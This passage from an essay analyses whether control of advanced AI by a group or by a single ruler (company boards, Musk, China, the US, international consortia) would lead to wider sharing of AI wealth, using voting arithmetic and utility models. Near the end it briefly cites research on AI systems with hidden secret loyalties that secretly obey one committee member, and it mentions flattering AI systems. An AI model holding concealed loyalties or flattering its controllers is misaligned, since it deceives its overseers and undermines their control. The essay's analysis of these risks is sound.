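The trustees' power is harder to judge. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they act mainly through the directors they choose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule them. Even before the share sale, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed to a rule that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without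 the trustees' consent. The trust agreement was not public, as *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes, so outsiders could not check the details.

Nobody has yet tested the trust in a serious dispute. If its directors tried to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, they might face the same problem that OpenAI's board did. Amodei's sister Daniela is the company's president and chairs the board, and the employees might well take the founders' side.

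The trustees have no financial stake, which removes one reason to favour shareholders over everyone else. They answer mainly to one another, so their characters and backgrounds matter a lot. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly help people in poor countries. Shah is therefore unusually likely to think about outsiders. The other trustees in October 2026 were a former head of the US central bank, a national security expert and a physicist.

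### SpaceX

Elon Musk's position at SpaceX is the clearest case of one person controlling a leading AI developer. SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, in early 2026. AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) reported that when the company listed its shares in June, Musk would be chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, with more than 82% of the votes. He could therefore win a vote even if every other shareholder opposed him, whereas a founder at Anthropic who wants something needs three others to agree.

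Musk still needs engineers and customers, and has to obey courts and regulators. Other people also own part of the company, so he would be giving away their money as well as his own. Earlier experiments suggest this could make someone less generous, because participants at Harvard sent back less when they chose for their group as well as themselves.

Musk has often predicted that AI and robots will provide everyone with a "universal high income", but this prediction gives nobody a claim on SpaceX's profits. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024.

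### China and the United States

Governments could take control of AI developers, or direct them so closely that formal ownership wouldn't matter. They could also tax the proceeds of AI, a power that private companies don't have over their competitors.

China's Communist Party formally governs collectively. Every five years, a congress elects a Central Committee of about 200 people, which then elects the Politburo, the small Standing Committee that leads it and the general secretary. But senior leaders settle the names beforehand. Xi Jinping has been general secretary since 2012, and the post has no term limit. The Central Committee could remove him in principle, but its members owe their careers to the leadership he heads. If a Chinese committee controlled advanced AI, it might therefore act as a single ruler would.

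The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members, and its leaders claim to serve all 1.4 billion Chinese citizens. In July 2025, China also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, alongside plans to help developing countries gain access to AI. These plans would mostly spread skills and technology. They don't commit China to sharing its AI wealth, and no court could make it do so.

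The United States divides power more clearly. The president runs the executive branch, but only Congress can pass taxes or approve spending, and voters can replace both. Congress can remove a president before the term ends with a majority vote in the House of Representatives and a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An American government in control of AI would answer to about 340 million people, or 4% of the world's population, and everyone else would have no vote.

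The US administration's AI plan of July 2025 made global technological dominance its goal and encouraged the export of American AI systems to allies. Poorer countries could gain a good deal from buying those systems, but selling them isn't generous sharing. A president could promise more in a treaty, but it would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and a later president might withdraw from it. An administration can also stop payments that Congress has already approved, as the 2025 freeze on foreign aid showed.

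### International projects

Several researchers have proposed that countries build advanced AI together. Their proposals differ widely in how they would divide votes and benefits, and a project could be called collective even if one country made all the important decisions.

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought suggested governing AGI through an organisation like Intelsat, which countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members had votes in proportion to their investment, and the United States began with 61%. So that it could not decide everything alone, important decisions also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped each member's votes at 40%.

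Intelsat also treated outsiders fairly well. Non-member countries could use its satellites, and it charged similar prices on busy and quiet routes, so profitable connections between rich countries helped pay for connections to poor ones. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. An AI project like this could give outsiders cheap access but no votes, and its members might later decide to run it for profit.

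CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote, although richer members pay more. Advocates of a "CERN for AI" often have in mind a similar publicly funded laboratory. Votes could instead be proportional to investment. In a project with ten members, a country that provided 60% of the money would then have 60% of the votes, compared with 10% under CERN's rule. But having so little influence under CERN's rule might deter the largest contributor from joining.

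CERN publishes its scientific results for everyone, including people in countries that don't fund it. Sharing knowledge this openly is generous, but it may be too dangerous for the most powerful AI systems. It also doesn't settle who would receive the income if a similar project produced something it could sell.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter arrangement in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, so it would have no rivals to fear, unlike a less complete coalition. It would distribute the benefits equitably among member countries. People in other countries would depend on the members' goodwill, and might have had no say in their government's decision not to join.

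The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested relying on companies instead. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) explores letting people all over the world buy shares in a company that develops advanced AI, which would spread ownership and its benefits across borders. Anthropic's share sale did this to a small extent, since retail investors in nine European countries could take part. According to Vonk, they and Swiss retail investors bought 9.7 million shares, less than 1% of all the shares sold. People with no savings, who would most need a share of AI wealth, could not buy any.

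### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed a more direct way to share. An AI company would sign a binding agreement to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. As with income tax brackets, each successive slice of profit would have a higher rate, and the brackets would be set as percentages of world economic output.

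Suppose that world output is $100 trillion a year, and that a company has agreed to these illustrative rates:

| Slice of yearly profit | Share of world output | Rate | Payment if profit is $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $9 billion |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% | $200 billion |
| Above $10 trillion | Over 10% | 50% | $0 |

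With a profit of $2 trillion, the company would pay $209 billion, or about 10%. Divided equally, this would come to about $25 for each person on Earth. With a profit of $20 trillion, it would pay $6.8 trillion, or about $820 per person, and still keep more than $13 trillion.

Today's companies would owe little or nothing at these rates. Alphabet, which owns Google, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, so it would have owed 1% of the last $32 billion, or about $320 million. Anthropic would owe nothing. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so even if it took in that much every quarter and had no costs, its profit would stay in the lowest bracket.

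This is why a company might be willing to sign. If its directors think there is a 1% chance of a $2 trillion profit, the promise costs them about $2 billion on average, and it could win them public goodwill and help them recruit idealistic staff. They would be much less likely to sign once they knew they had won. But a company rich enough to owe trillions might also be powerful enough to break its contract, or it might move its profits somewhere the agreement didn't apply.

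### What the companies have promised

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. In 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares.

Replacing the caps on investors' returns with a 26% stake for the nonprofit may have made the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse off if it is wildly successful, when there would be most to share. Suppose that all the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion. If the company paid out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the caps, compared with $312 billion from the stake. If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, compared with $2.6 trillion from the stake. The nonprofit also received a right to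 more shares if their price rises enough, which would narrow that gap.

The Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. It could give directly to poor people abroad, but nothing compels it to spend a particular amount on them. If it spent its money on something plainly uncharitable, the two attorneys general could take it to court. Both are elected and answer to the voters of their own states.

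In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, which might donate to nonprofits or distribute money directly to particular populations (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The 847 million shares were worth about $70 billion at November's offer price, or $8 to $9 for each person on Earth. The fund can receive up to 2% more each time the share price rises by another 50%. If the price more than tripled, the fund's stake could reach roughly 11%, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). As with the Windfall Clause, the share for outsiders would grow with the company's success.

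The additions are optional, unlike payments under the Windfall Clause. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, not an independent charity. According to the registration statement, as quoted by Token Runner, Anthropic's board decides what the fund distributes until it approves a separate governance structure, and the fund's shares may be donated or "otherwise sold". Anthropic has so far not given away most of the money it has set aside.

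The founders have promised more as individuals than the company has promised through the fund. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that they own about 240 million shares each, so the seven pledges are worth about $112 billion at the offer price. But money given to charity may not reach the world's poorest people, and a general pledge to give to charity doesn't name anyone who could demand the money.

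Outsiders would also struggle to use the companies' public benefit status. Under Delaware law, the people such a company is supposed to benefit can't sue it for neglecting them. Only shareholders can, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million worth was about 24,000 shares. Even then, a judge would be unlikely to overrule directors who had weighed the interests honestly and decided to give away very little.

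A law can also fail to guarantee the payments it sets out. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, using a formula set by law. In 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the money, even though he needed these residents' votes, and each received $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the legislature and governor had to approve the payment each year, like any other spending.

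| Controller | Decision rule | Ingroup | Outsiders | Binding duty to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Foundation's board appoints the company's directors | Directors, staff and investors | Almost everyone else | Charitable purpose, but no fixed amount |
| Anthropic | Trust elects four directors; founders' majority controls votes for three | Founders, trustees, staff and shareholders | Almost everyone else | Duty to balance interests, but no fixed amount |
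| SpaceX | Musk has over 82% of votes | Musk and other shareholders | Almost everyone else | None |
| China | Party leadership, with one dominant leader | Party and, more loosely, citizens | Foreigners | None to foreigners |
| United States | President and Congress | Voters | Foreigners | None to foreigners without a treaty |
| Intelsat-style project | Votes by investment, with limits on the largest member | Member states | Other countries | Depends on the treaty |
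| CERN-style project | One vote per member state | Member states | Other countries | Depends on the treaty |
| MAGIC | Joint control by member states | Signatories | Other countries | To signatories, if the treaty required it |

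## Would control by a group make generous sharing of AI wealth more or less likely?

Whether a group would share more than a single ruler depends mainly on whether most of its likely members favour generous sharing. If most do, a committee that votes will usually share. If most don't, it will usually refuse, and outsiders would have a better chance with one person picked from the same pool. Nobody knows whether most of the people who might end up controlling advanced AI favour generous sharing.

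### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose each candidate independently has a 30% chance of favouring generous sharing. A single ruler then has a 30% chance of sharing. A committee of nine that decides by majority needs at least five members in favour. There are 126 ways to pick five members out of nine, so the chance that exactly five are in favour is 126 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7⁴, or 7.4%. Adding the chances of six, seven, eight and nine gives the committee a 9.9% chance of sharing. If each candidate's chance is instead 70%, the committee's chance is 90.1%.

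| Who has to agree | Chance of sharing if 30% of candidates favour it | Chance of sharing if 70% do |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 30% | 70% |
| Five of nine, to start sharing | 10% | 90% |
| Six of nine, to start sharing | 2.5% | 73% |
| All nine, to start sharing | 0.002% | 4% |
| All nine, to stop sharing | 96% | 99.998% |

The likelihood of sharing depends heavily on the majority required. When 70% of candidates are generous, a committee that decides by simple majority is much more likely to share than a single ruler. With a two-thirds rule it is only slightly more likely to share, and if all nine members must agree, it is far less likely. The last row uses the same unanimity rule but starts from a policy of sharing, so a single generous member can keep that policy in place. People who wanted a committee to share could therefore do more by making sharing the default than by looking for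 more generous members.

The table doesn't help much if we have no idea which column applies. If the pool is equally likely to be 30% or 70% generous, the average chance of sharing is 50% for both a single ruler and a majority of nine. The committee is more likely than the ruler to do what most of its pool would do, which is good for outsiders only if the pool is mostly generous.

### When members think alike

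These figures are based on the assumption that members' views are independent, meaning that knowing what one member wants doesn't help predict what another wants. This is rarely true of real committees. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out that when a handful of people seize power, they are likely to be a close-knit group with similar backgrounds, such as employees of the same AI company.

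If all nine members always agreed, the committee would act like a single ruler, sharing 30% of the time if drawn from the less generous pool and 70% if drawn from the more generous one. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that they all hold the same view and a 50% chance that they decide independently. A majority would then share about 20% of the time with members from the less generous pool and 80% with members from the more generous one. The more often members think alike, the closer the committee's chance of sharing is to a single ruler's, whether that makes sharing more or less likely.

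Members can also influence each other after they join, which changes each member's 70% chance of favouring sharing. A nine-member committee deciding by majority is still more likely to share than a single ruler with a 70% chance, as long as each member's chance falls by no more than about 12 percentage points, to 58%. In the Southampton experiment, among participants who expected to discuss their choice, 86% of individuals cooperated, compared with 50% of group members, a difference of 36 points. If being in a group also reduced generosity towards outsiders from 86% to 50%, a single ruler would share 86% of the time and a committee half the time. But that experiment was a prisoner's dilemma, and most of the dictator games showed no fall.

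### Very bad and very good rulers

Requiring a majority vote gives outsiders good protection against cruel people in power. Seth Herd, who is fairly optimistic about one-person rule, still puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10%. If 5% of candidates would actively mistreat outsiders, there is a 5% chance that a single ruler would, but only about a 1 in 30,000 chance that a majority of nine independent members would.

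Almost all of this protection disappears if the members think alike. If there is a 50% chance that all nine hold the same view, the risk is 2.5%, still half the risk with a single ruler. A junta whose members all came from the same violent movement might not be much safer than its leader ruling alone.

The protection also depends on members having to act together. If each of the nine had an AI that could do terrible damage on its own, there would be a 37% chance that at least one of them was among the dangerous 5%. Herd's case against spreading powerful AI widely rests on this sort of danger, which comes from giving each person a separate weapon. A committee that controls one AI system by majority vote avoids it.

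A committee that votes also makes it unlikely that extremely generous people will control the wealth. If 5% of candidates would give nearly everything away, they too would hold a majority only about once in 30,000 times. These people could do more good if each member controlled a separate part of the wealth. With the less generous pool, there is a 96% chance that at least one of nine owners would share, and a ninth of a vast fortune might be enough to make everyone else rich.

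Forethought uses a similar idea to estimate how many people should hold power. In its model, most people care only about resources near home, so they would give up distant galaxies for little in return. A few people, called bodhisattvas, want to fill those galaxies with flourishing beings. Rivals, who may be just as rare, want the galaxies for something else, and the two groups divide them in proportion to their numbers. If each group makes up 1 in 10,000 people, the bodhisattvas' expected share is 0.01% when one person rules, 0.09% when nine people do, and 43% when 10,000 do. Their expected share never exceeds 50%, however many people hold power.

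Forethought's models of several benefits and dangers put the ideal number of powerholders between 10,000 and a million. Its overall best guess is higher, because the models leave out considerations such as the unfairness of concentrated power. The modelled range depends heavily on how common bodhisattvas are, which Forethought puts anywhere from 1 in 4 people to 1 in a million. If the true figure is anywhere near 1 in a million, a group of nine rulers is hardly better than a single ruler.

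### Does abundance make sharing cheap?

Many optimists think it matters less than it seems who controls advanced AI, because AI would create so much wealth that giving would cost almost nothing. Scott Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* makes this argument half-jokingly. It notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised to give away 10% of his wealth, so even if a few oligarchs ended up with everything, the worst outcome for Alexander's worried Silicon Valley readers would be owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. *On Owning Galaxies* replies that assuming today's property rights would survive such a change shows a lack of imagination.

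Even if they did survive, the amount shared would depend on what the controller wanted. Suppose the controller keeps *k*, gives outsiders *g*, and tries to maximize ln *k* + *w* ln *g*. The logarithm (ln) means that doubling someone's money adds the same satisfaction whether they start with $1,000 or $1 billion. The weight *w* is how much the controller cares about outsiders compared with itself.

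An extra dollar kept adds 1/*k* to the controller's satisfaction, and an extra dollar given away adds *w*/*g*. If one were larger, the controller could do better by moving money towards it, so the best split makes them equal, which gives *g* = *wk*. The fraction shared is then *g*/(*k* + *g*), or *w*/(1 + *w*). With *w* = 0.1, the controller gives away 9.1%, and with *w* = 0.01, about 1%.

The total amount of wealth doesn't appear in the formula. Greater wealth makes an extra dollar less valuable to the controller and to outsiders at the same rate, so the controller has no reason to give away a larger fraction.

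This may be quite realistic. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* notes that people who learn that a charity does an enormous amount of good per dollar rarely start giving a larger share of their income. It also shows that the same pattern appears if a person is a compromise between a selfish self and a moral self that bargain as equals.

Outsiders receive more as the controller's income grows, although the fraction shared stays the same. The table below compares a yearly income of $100 trillion, roughly the size of today's world economy, with one a thousand times as large. The sums per person assume 8.2 billion outsiders.

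| What the controller wants | Shared from $100 trillion | Shared from $100,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic satisfaction, weight of 0.01 on outsiders | 1%, or $120 each | 1%, or $120,000 each |
| Nothing for themselves beyond $1 trillion | 99%, or $12,000 each | 99.999%, or $12 million each |
| To be further ahead of outsiders, at least as much as to help them | Nothing | Nothing |

In the first row, someone who cares about outsiders only one-hundredth as much as about themselves still makes everyone on Earth comfortable, provided the total is large enough. This is a good argument for the optimists, but it assumes the controller cares about outsiders at least a little, since a controller who never thought about them would share nothing at any level of wealth.

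The second row describes wants that can be fully satisfied. In a discussion of *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, one commenter asks what anyone could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one. On this view, a ruler soon runs out of things to buy, and even one with only slight goodwill would give the remaining wealth to everyone else.

Another commenter answers that a whole planet might let its owner live twice as long. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* develops this objection in reply to a scenario where AI goes well but existing wealth turns into permanent ownership of space. More mansions soon stop adding much to anyone's life, but more resources for running a mind may lengthen its life almost in proportion. If so, a person with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times longer than a person with one, and would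 have a selfish reason to keep them all.

In the third row, the controller also cares about relative gain, putting a weight *r* on the ratio between what they keep and what outsiders get. The fraction shared falls to (*w* − *r*)/(1 + *w*), or to zero once *r* is as large as *w*. A controller with *w* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.05 gives 4.5% instead of 9.1%. Again the total doesn't matter, so growth would not increase the fraction shared.

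However, wanting to be first is much less harmful than wanting the largest possible lead. A ruler with $100 trillion could give away 99% and still have $1 trillion, while each outsider had about $12,000. So people who only want to be the richest person alive can be extremely generous. The experiments in which groups paid to get further ahead suggest that some people want the lead itself, but they don't show that those people would care as much about extending a lead that was already a million to one.

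### How the number of owners affects giving

If personal wants can be satisfied, a group would keep more than a single ruler because it has more people to satisfy. If each person wanted $1 trillion of the $100 trillion, a single ruler would share 99%, a group of nine would share 91%, and a group of 100 would share nothing. Forethought generally favours spreading power widely but accepts that a dictator may give more in this case. At the higher level of wealth, the difference would hardly matter, because even a group of 100 would share 99.9%.

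If satisfaction is logarithmic, the number of people in control matters less than whether they decide together. Suppose nine equal owners each put a weight of 0.1 on outsiders' well-being, whoever pays for it. If they choose one policy for all of them, they give away 9.1% of their wealth, the same share as one ruler would. If each decides alone, each hopes the others will pay. Each then keeps some amount *k*, and the nine together give only 0.1 × *k* out of a total of 9.1 × *k*, or 1.1%.

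So separate ownership works better when one owner is very generous and the others are not, and worse when everyone is mildly generous. A committee could get some of the benefits of both arrangements by taxing its members at an agreed rate while leaving each free to give more.

When selfish wants never run out, a group deciding jointly can share more with outsiders than a single ruler would. Suppose each of nine owners values a dollar for outsiders at 20 cents, however much anyone has already given. A single ruler with these tastes would keep everything, because each dollar given away would leave them 80 cents worse off. But if the nine owners agree to give a dollar each, outsiders receive nine dollars, which is worth $1.80 to each owner.

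In general, a deal like this is worth making only if each person's weight on outsiders is more than one divided by the number of people in the deal. The threshold is about 11% for nine owners and one millionth for a million. In one of Forethought's examples, a million people each value a widely shared good a thousandth as much as their own private projects. If they pay for it together, each is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

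This is the best theoretical reason to expect large electorates to be more generous than small boards. But each voter would prefer that others paid, so sharing on this scale requires a government with the power to tax. Voters may also prefer to spend the money on their own country. Forethought imagines a world of 10 billion people, including a billion nationalists from one country. These nationalists value a dollar spent on their nation at 1 cent and a dollar spent on the world at a hundredth of a cent. Cooperating with a billion compatriots to help the nation is therefore worth ten times as much to them as cooperating with all 10 billion people to help the world. Such voters would agree to share widely among themselves, much as democracies do today, and leave foreigners with very little.

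### The case that a group would share less

Members of a group have to justify themselves to each other but rarely to the people they could have helped. A director who wants to give away a tenth of the profits must defend this to colleagues and shareholders who would lose by it. Anyone who proposes keeping the money can present it as loyalty, and once just one other person agrees, it starts to sound like common sense. If the group has also just beaten a rival, its members may have learned to enjoy being ahead. These pressures don't depend on fear, so they wouldn't necessarily fade once the group was secure.

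But it is less clear that a single ruler would escape them. A president or chief executive usually answers to somebody and spends other people's money. Even a ruler who answered to no one would have companions, and Forethought expects them to be yes-men who depend on the ruler completely and won't argue for different values. It thinks having 10 to 100 powerholders would provide most of the benefit of exposing rulers to equals who disagree with them. This would work only if the powerholders spent time with each other instead of retreating into private circles of friends and flattering AI systems.

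Good intentions may not be enough to make either an individual or a group share generously. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that people fall far short of their own moral standards. A ruler who believed in generosity could put off sharing forever. If they ruled with others, their colleagues might remind them to share, or might give them reasons to delay further.

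Control by a formal committee may also turn into rule by one person. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that the chief executive of a company with artificial general intelligence could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups adds that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so the other committee members might discover too late that the AI they thought they jointly controlled was obeying only one of them.

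The risk that one member takes over could cancel the benefit of a generous pool. Suppose a random candidate from the pool would share 70% of the time and a majority of nine would share 90% of the time, but there is a 40% chance that one member takes over. If someone willing to take over is only 30% likely to share, the overall chance of sharing is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30%, or 66%. That is slightly worse than the 70% chance from openly giving power to one random candidate.

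### The case that a group would share more

The simplest advantage of a group is that it can include more people from the start, so fewer depend on anyone's generosity. A coalition of the United States, the European Union, India and China would have about 44% of the world's population, compared with 4% for the United States. Even if each government shared the proceeds only with its own citizens, the coalition would reach more than ten times as many people as the United States would alone.

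Governments have some reason to form such a coalition while the race is still undecided. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that when total resources are about to grow enormously, taking everything is worth little more than taking a fair share, and trying to take everything risks opposition and possibly a ruinous war. People are also more likely to support a plan that seems reasonably fair.

Coalitions tend to admit those who have something to contribute or could cause trouble, though, and the poorest countries often have neither money nor advanced technology. A government could also join on behalf of its citizens and then keep the wealth for its leaders. Including 44% of humanity would be much better than including 4%, but the other 56% would still be outsiders.

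A group can also keep a promise for longer than one person's lifetime. Suppose a generous ruler has three successors, each with a 70% chance of being generous. The chance that all three continue the policy is 0.7³, or 34%. If the successors are instead three nine-member committees, each with all new members drawn from the same pool and deciding by majority, the chance is 73%. With the less generous pool, where each person has a 30% chance of being generous, the chance is about 3% under rulers and 0.1% under committees.

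This advantage may shrink if advanced AI lets a ruler live for centuries or carries out the ruler's instructions after death. It also wouldn't help outsiders if the promise was to keep everything for insiders. An ungenerous institution can replace its members one at a time without changing, so it can stay ungenerous long after a single ruler would have died, unless AI kept that ruler alive.

Several owners can also make each other share, while a single ruler has nobody to make them do so. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which the owners of the robots need each other's cooperation and cooperate only with those who make a yearly payment to everyone else. Tax systems already work somewhat like this. Each rich person pays partly because other rich people's taxes support the courts that would punish anyone who didn't.

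Trammell and Ho consider such an arrangement fragile and know of nobody who proposes relying on it. A shock or renewed bargaining among the owners could end it, and the people receiving the money would have no say. The owners could just as easily agree to punish anybody who gave too much away, for instance because it made the others look bad.

### Giving outsiders some control

In all these arguments, outsiders depend on someone else's decision. Their position would be stronger if they controlled part of the wealth themselves. Trammell and Ho arrange proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give to ordinary people. A universal basic income gives people money but no capital. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns capital on their behalf, and under universal basic capital they own the shares directly. In the proposal that gives them the most control, each citizen would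 own some machines and could switch them off, which would work much like a strike.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, another essay by Alexander, gives one reason for this: governments may neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need. Even so, Alexander thinks the world could become so rich that a tiny amount of redistribution and private charity would be enough. Trammell and Ho add that developed countries still make large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour is worth little to them. But those people have two advantages over foreigners, since they can vote and nearly everyone expects to be old one day.

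Giving people ownership helps only if they keep it. When Russia privatised state companies after the fall of the Soviet Union, it gave citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* therefore proposes shares in space resources that nobody can sell, borrow against or lease out for a thousand years. It also suggests allocating only some of the resources now and leaving the rest for later generations to divide. A commenter on the essay objects that people could claim more in later rounds by copying themselves.

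Property law would not stop a controller who already had a monopoly on force, so these measures would have to be in place before anyone gained one. The machines would also have to obey their owners in practice. If they did, outsiders could respond to bad treatment, and the situation would no longer resemble a dictator game.

### Where laboratory groups differ from AI controllers

Almost all the direct evidence comparing groups with individuals comes from people who could not do much harm and did not stay together for long. Some of the differences between laboratory groups and real ones suggest that real groups would compare better with single rulers than laboratory groups do with individuals, and others suggest they would compare worse.

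| In most experiments | With a secure AI controller | Effect on a group's generosity compared with one ruler's |
|---|---|---|
| Each side can hurt the other | Outsiders can't hurt the controller | More generous, because groups' extra distrust should fade |
| In repeated games, cooperation pays in later rounds | Outsiders have little to offer in return | Less generous, because groups lose their main reason to learn cooperation |
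| The other side is about the same size | Outsiders are billions of scattered people | Unclear, because they are less like rivals but easier to ignore |
| Members have just met | Members may have worked together for years | Unclear, because they may be more loyal but also readier to object |
| Outsiders often can't tell who decided | The world knows who the members are | More generous, if they care about their reputation |
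| Members have equal votes | One person often dominates | Closer to one ruler, whether better or worse |
| Researchers assign roles at random | People fight for power or appoint each other | More generous, if a fight for sole power favours ruthless people |
| The money is small and unearned | The fortune is vast, and members may feel they earned it | Unclear, because this could affect both kinds of controller |

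Some of these effects are probably much larger than others, so they don't simply cancel out. The way people gain power could easily matter more than everything else in the table. An appointed board of nine might be more generous than a ruler who had fought for sole power, even if sitting on the board made each member slightly less generous.

A founder could also gain sole control peacefully by building a successful company, while a junta could seize power by force. How each had treated people who couldn't fight back would be a better guide to which of them to trust than the number of people in charge.

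If 1% of the wealth from AI could make everyone comfortable, how often groups give nothing may matter more than how much they give on average. Experiments with groups have rarely had enough participants to measure that frequency well.
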